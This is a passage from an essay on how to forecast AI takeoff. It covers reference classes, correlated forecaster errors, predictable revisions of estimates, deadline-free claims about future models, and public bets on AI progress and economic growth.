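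The result changes if we count units of research effort instead of years. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that research effort has been roughly tripling each year. At that rate, next year's effort will be twice that of all previous years combined, and the same rule gives a chance of about 67%. The fortyfold difference comes entirely from the choice of unit. Neither figure is a usable forecast, because counting years treats 1970 as just as good an opportunity as 2027, and counting effort assumes that every unit of effort is equally likely to set off an explosion.

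Other reference classes support different conclusions. Recent forecasts of AI benchmarks were mostly too low. Curves that reach infinity at a finite date have a poor record, and the date when von Foerster's curve had world population becoming infinite has now passed. New technologies such as electricity took decades to change the economy. A forecaster can use all three, because each bears on a different premise. The benchmark record is relevant to whether AI will soon automate programming, the record of curves that reach infinity to whether growth will keep accelerating, and the history of electricity to how quickly society will change.

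### Errors that are not independent

Long lists of mistaken forecasts look like a lot of evidence, but forecasters who share sources tend to make the same mistakes. If n forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their combined judgment is worth about as much as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, 25 people are worth about two.

Some forecasters notice that their estimates depend on whom they have been talking to. A participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* says that his median date for superintelligence is decades away after talking to certain colleagues, and less than ten years away after talking to Daniel Kokotajlo. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centers on an intelligence explosion. Someone who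 spends a week there may hear many opinions that all come from the same few models and essays.

The same caution applies to benchmarks. If models beat three benchmarks earlier than forecast, treating the results as independent evidence and applying the original example's percentages three times raises the probability of takeoff to 57%, above that of rapid progress. But if models beat all three because companies learned to train them on problems with checkable answers, the results amount to little more than one observation, and the probability of takeoff stays near 35%.

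Forecasters also have no track record on the point in dispute, which is what happens after AI automates research. Their records cover test scores, revenue and release dates. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes a similar gap for AI systems that make forecasts. They now match or beat the best people on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, but nobody knows how quickly that skill declines on other kinds of question. His first example of such a question is the conditional forecast, which, like Premise 3, predicts what would follow if some event occurred.

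### Revisions that a forecaster could see coming

A forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next month should raise it now. If someone puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at 40%, but thinks the next major model is equally likely to raise that to 60% or leave it unchanged, their estimate today should be 50%, the average of the two. More generally, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is.

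Forecast updates can be larger in one direction than in the other. Someone at 40% may reasonably expect a one-third chance of rising to 60% and a two-thirds chance of falling to 30%. A long run of small updates in one direction can therefore be consistent with good calibration.

Median dates are trickier, because they can move later in a predictable way. If AI has a constant 10% chance of reaching a milestone each year, the median is always about 6.6 years away. Each year that passes without the milestone moves the median a year later, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. The 10% chance that the milestone arrives that year balances this shift.

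In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its medians later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier three times. The reversal is mildly reassuring, since a biased group would be more likely to keep moving the same way. The three consecutive moves earlier are only weak evidence of bias, because if each move were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time. The evidence after *AI 2027* came out was also mixed. FutureSearch, a forecasting startup that had contributed to the scenario, favored a much slower takeoff. One of its reasons was that Anthropic, if it was the company most focused on speeding up its own research, was also the most likely to slow down for safety.

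Even a perfect forecaster would keep revising their forecast during an explosion. In the model by Li and colleagues, progress arrives as separate ideas at random times. Uncertainty about the remaining time therefore shrinks only in proportion to that time. If each idea doubles software quality, the remaining time at the start is probably between 10 and 32 months. Once ideas arrive about four times as often, the range is 2.4 to 8 months, so the longest plausible wait is still more than three times the shortest.

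METR's report on Anthropic prompted unusually large revisions to forecasts. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) covered experts who now thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. Tadepalli finds the direction of such updates "suspiciously asymmetric" and mentions people who posted that the report made them feel physically ill. He became less comfortable with his own first reaction as he thought about what the estimates implied and as new evidence came in.

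Forecasters can check for asymmetry by asking how far the opposite finding would have moved them. If someone started at 30%, thought METR was equally likely to find a doubling or not, and moved to 50% when it did, they should have been ready to fall to 10% if it did not. Google DeepMind's statement in October that its progress had not sped up significantly was a partial substitute for that opposite finding. People who ignored the statement and then moved sharply on METR's findings were probably treating the two kinds of news differently, unless they had good reason to trust METR much more.

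Mowshowitz had proposed another explanation four days before Tadepalli's post. Many of the revisions looked to him like updates that people should have made earlier, since the companies had been describing the speed-up for months.

This would explain a large move in one direction, but it does not fit everyone. The AI Futures Project had followed the companies' statements closely, and its August model still gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up it inferred from METR's report. For that group, the report was new evidence or a sign that the model was wrong. An overdue correction should also happen only once. Moving a forecast earlier again after the next report would suggest that the forecaster is still reacting too little, while moving it back later would suggest an overreaction in November.

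Mowshowitz adds that failed predictions matter less than what happens next. That is right when a forecaster gives an argument others can check, but a track record matters more when the forecast is an unexplained hunch.

### "Future models will answer that"

When someone points out that AI fails at a task, people often reply that future models will manage it. Patel gave a version of this reply to the reader who saw no dramatic gains from AI at work. He called it "totally wrong" to think that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. But his forecast was for 2030, so a model's failure in 2026 cannot refute it.

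The reply becomes a proper forecast when it names a task, a date, a probability and a judge. For example, "models will soon do office work" could become "there is a 60% chance that by the end of 2027 a public model will meet Epoch AI's standard for employees on at least half of the tasks it tested in November 2026, as graded by Epoch's staff." No model met the standard on any of those tasks in November, so the claim could fail.

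Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil ended Patel's interview with predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If Erdil is right about the games and the laundry, many people who doubt today's models will be surprised, but the result will fit his slower forecast just as well as a fast one.

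Skeptics can record their forecasts too. A blogger who had been looking forward to gloating over *AI 2027* at Christmas 2027 realized that this would not count without a public record, and so published *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025). It predicts, among other things, that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. That prediction has a deadline but no one appointed to judge it, and two readers could already score it differently based on METR's findings.

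A forecast's deadline matters less for a decision that takes effect years later. A student choosing a six-year medical course, or a government planning a power station, has to consider what AI will be able to do when the course ends or the station opens. Judging only by current models amounts to forecasting that AI will not improve. But future models can't help a hospital that needs software this month.

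The reply can never be proven wrong without a deadline, because there is always another model to wait for. Skeptics' predictions that AI progress will stop soon have the same problem. Luu compares Ed Zitron, who kept predicting the end of progress, with Ray Kurzweil, who kept predicting extremely fast progress, because either could move the date after a miss. His most extreme example is the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who in 1968 forecast mass starvation. In 2015, after food production had outpaced population for decades, Ehrlich said his language would be even more apocalyptic if he were writing then.

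The reply can also assume what it is supposed to prove. Suppose a skeptic argues that AI researchers won't be able to build an expert doctor because they lack feedback from patients. Answering that a superhuman AI researcher will find a way takes premise 4 for granted. Evidence that models already learn difficult work from little feedback would be a better answer.

### What bets can settle

A bet forces people to agree on terms, and the odds limit how unsure they can be. In 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet their credibility, not money, on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The AI had to be built before the contest it entered. Christiano put the probability of a win below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

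If the AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability that Christiano had (log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1). If it did not, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit (log₂(92 ÷ 84)). Christiano also said beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%.

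Yudkowsky won the bet. According to a comment below the post, Christiano confirmed the result after AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a page on the play-money prediction market Manifold, Christiano said that people had confused "by the end of 2025" with "before the 2025 IMO", the deadline in his bet.

The result is weaker evidence about takeoff than Christiano's planned jump to 50% suggests. He had said he would update less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, as happened. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* explains that the 2025 contest had one extremely hard problem, which the AI systems did not solve, while the others were easy to medium. Solving those showed better reliability but no clear new ability. When a reader objected to doubling Yudkowsky's weight over a single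 question, Christiano agreed it would be reasonable not to update much.

The pair had also looked for something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that Christiano could win more credit. They found no clean disagreement that would be settled in time. Bets about takeoff generally have this problem, because people who disagree about the explosion may expect similar events until shortly before it. Christiano wrote, "I don't think worldviews usually get falsified so much as modestly undermined."

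*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a broader bet that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made in December 2024. Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to writing Pulitzer-caliber books and making Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human help. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage gives $20,000 if he does. Brundage therefore needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. If the tasks were independent, he would need about an 89% chance on each.

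The bet is still open. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but that estimate is now almost two years old. A panel of judges will have broad discretion, and they may need it for cases like the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which might be great enough to count as a discovery, although a mathematician guided the AI for months. The bet also leaves out robotics and limits each task to roughly a million dollars of computing power and ten person-weeks of effort.

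In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander $5,000 on a different question, whether the American economy would still be normal on 14 February 2029. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes his reason for using economic statistics, which is that vague terms like AGI let people move the goalposts. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists all 17 conditions, and deBoer would lose if even one failed. They include:

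- unemployment no higher than 18%
- GDP no more than 30% below or 35% above its February 2026 level
- productivity growth of no more than 8% in any year or 20% over the three years
- no official occupational category losing half its jobs

Alexander does not seem to have accepted. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) reports that he balked and suggested a ten-year period instead. Three years would be a poor test of his views, because in *My AI Opinions* he allows for a longer gap than that between AGI and its full effect on jobs, mainly due to regulation.

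The terms could also let either man win for the wrong reason. DeBoer would win even with unemployment at a disastrous 17%. He could lose if AI replaced half of the country's translators, depending on whether "category" means a broad group or a single occupation. Traders gave him a 61% chance in February. On Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal*, which prices the conditions separately, the jobs condition was at 71% and most others were around 90%. If the conditions were independent, the chance of all 17 holding would be about 13%. If they tended to fail together, it could be as high as 71%, so the market's 61% implies that traders mostly expect either a normal economy or a very abnormal one.

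A skeptic can also lose a bet because of poorly chosen terms. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, the skeptic needs OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue to fall below set levels. A commenter calculated that both companies had passed their 2026 thresholds early in the year. The skeptic would therefore lose even if AI share prices collapsed in December.

A bet from August 2026 has much tighter terms. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others stake $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, real American GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year. The agreement specifies the official data series, excludes rebounds from recessions, counts only humans in the population and includes a procedure for close results. The odds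 imply a 20% chance of such growth. Growth that fast would be extraordinary, so a win for MacAskill's side would be strong evidence of an economic transformation. A loss would be weaker evidence about takeoff, because AI could far exceed human ability while regulation and slow adoption held the economy back.

Someone who bets that the world will end also cannot use money won afterward, so the economist Bryan Caplan pays upfront. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) describes how he gave Greg Colburn $250, which Colburn will repay as $500 plus inflation if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky accepted the same terms in 2017. Ignoring interest, Colburn comes out ahead only if the chance of the world ending is above 50%. Someone who put it at 10% would break even by repaying $278, which is less than 3% interest a year. That bet would be almost identical to an ordinary loan,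 so it could reveal very little about what either person believed.
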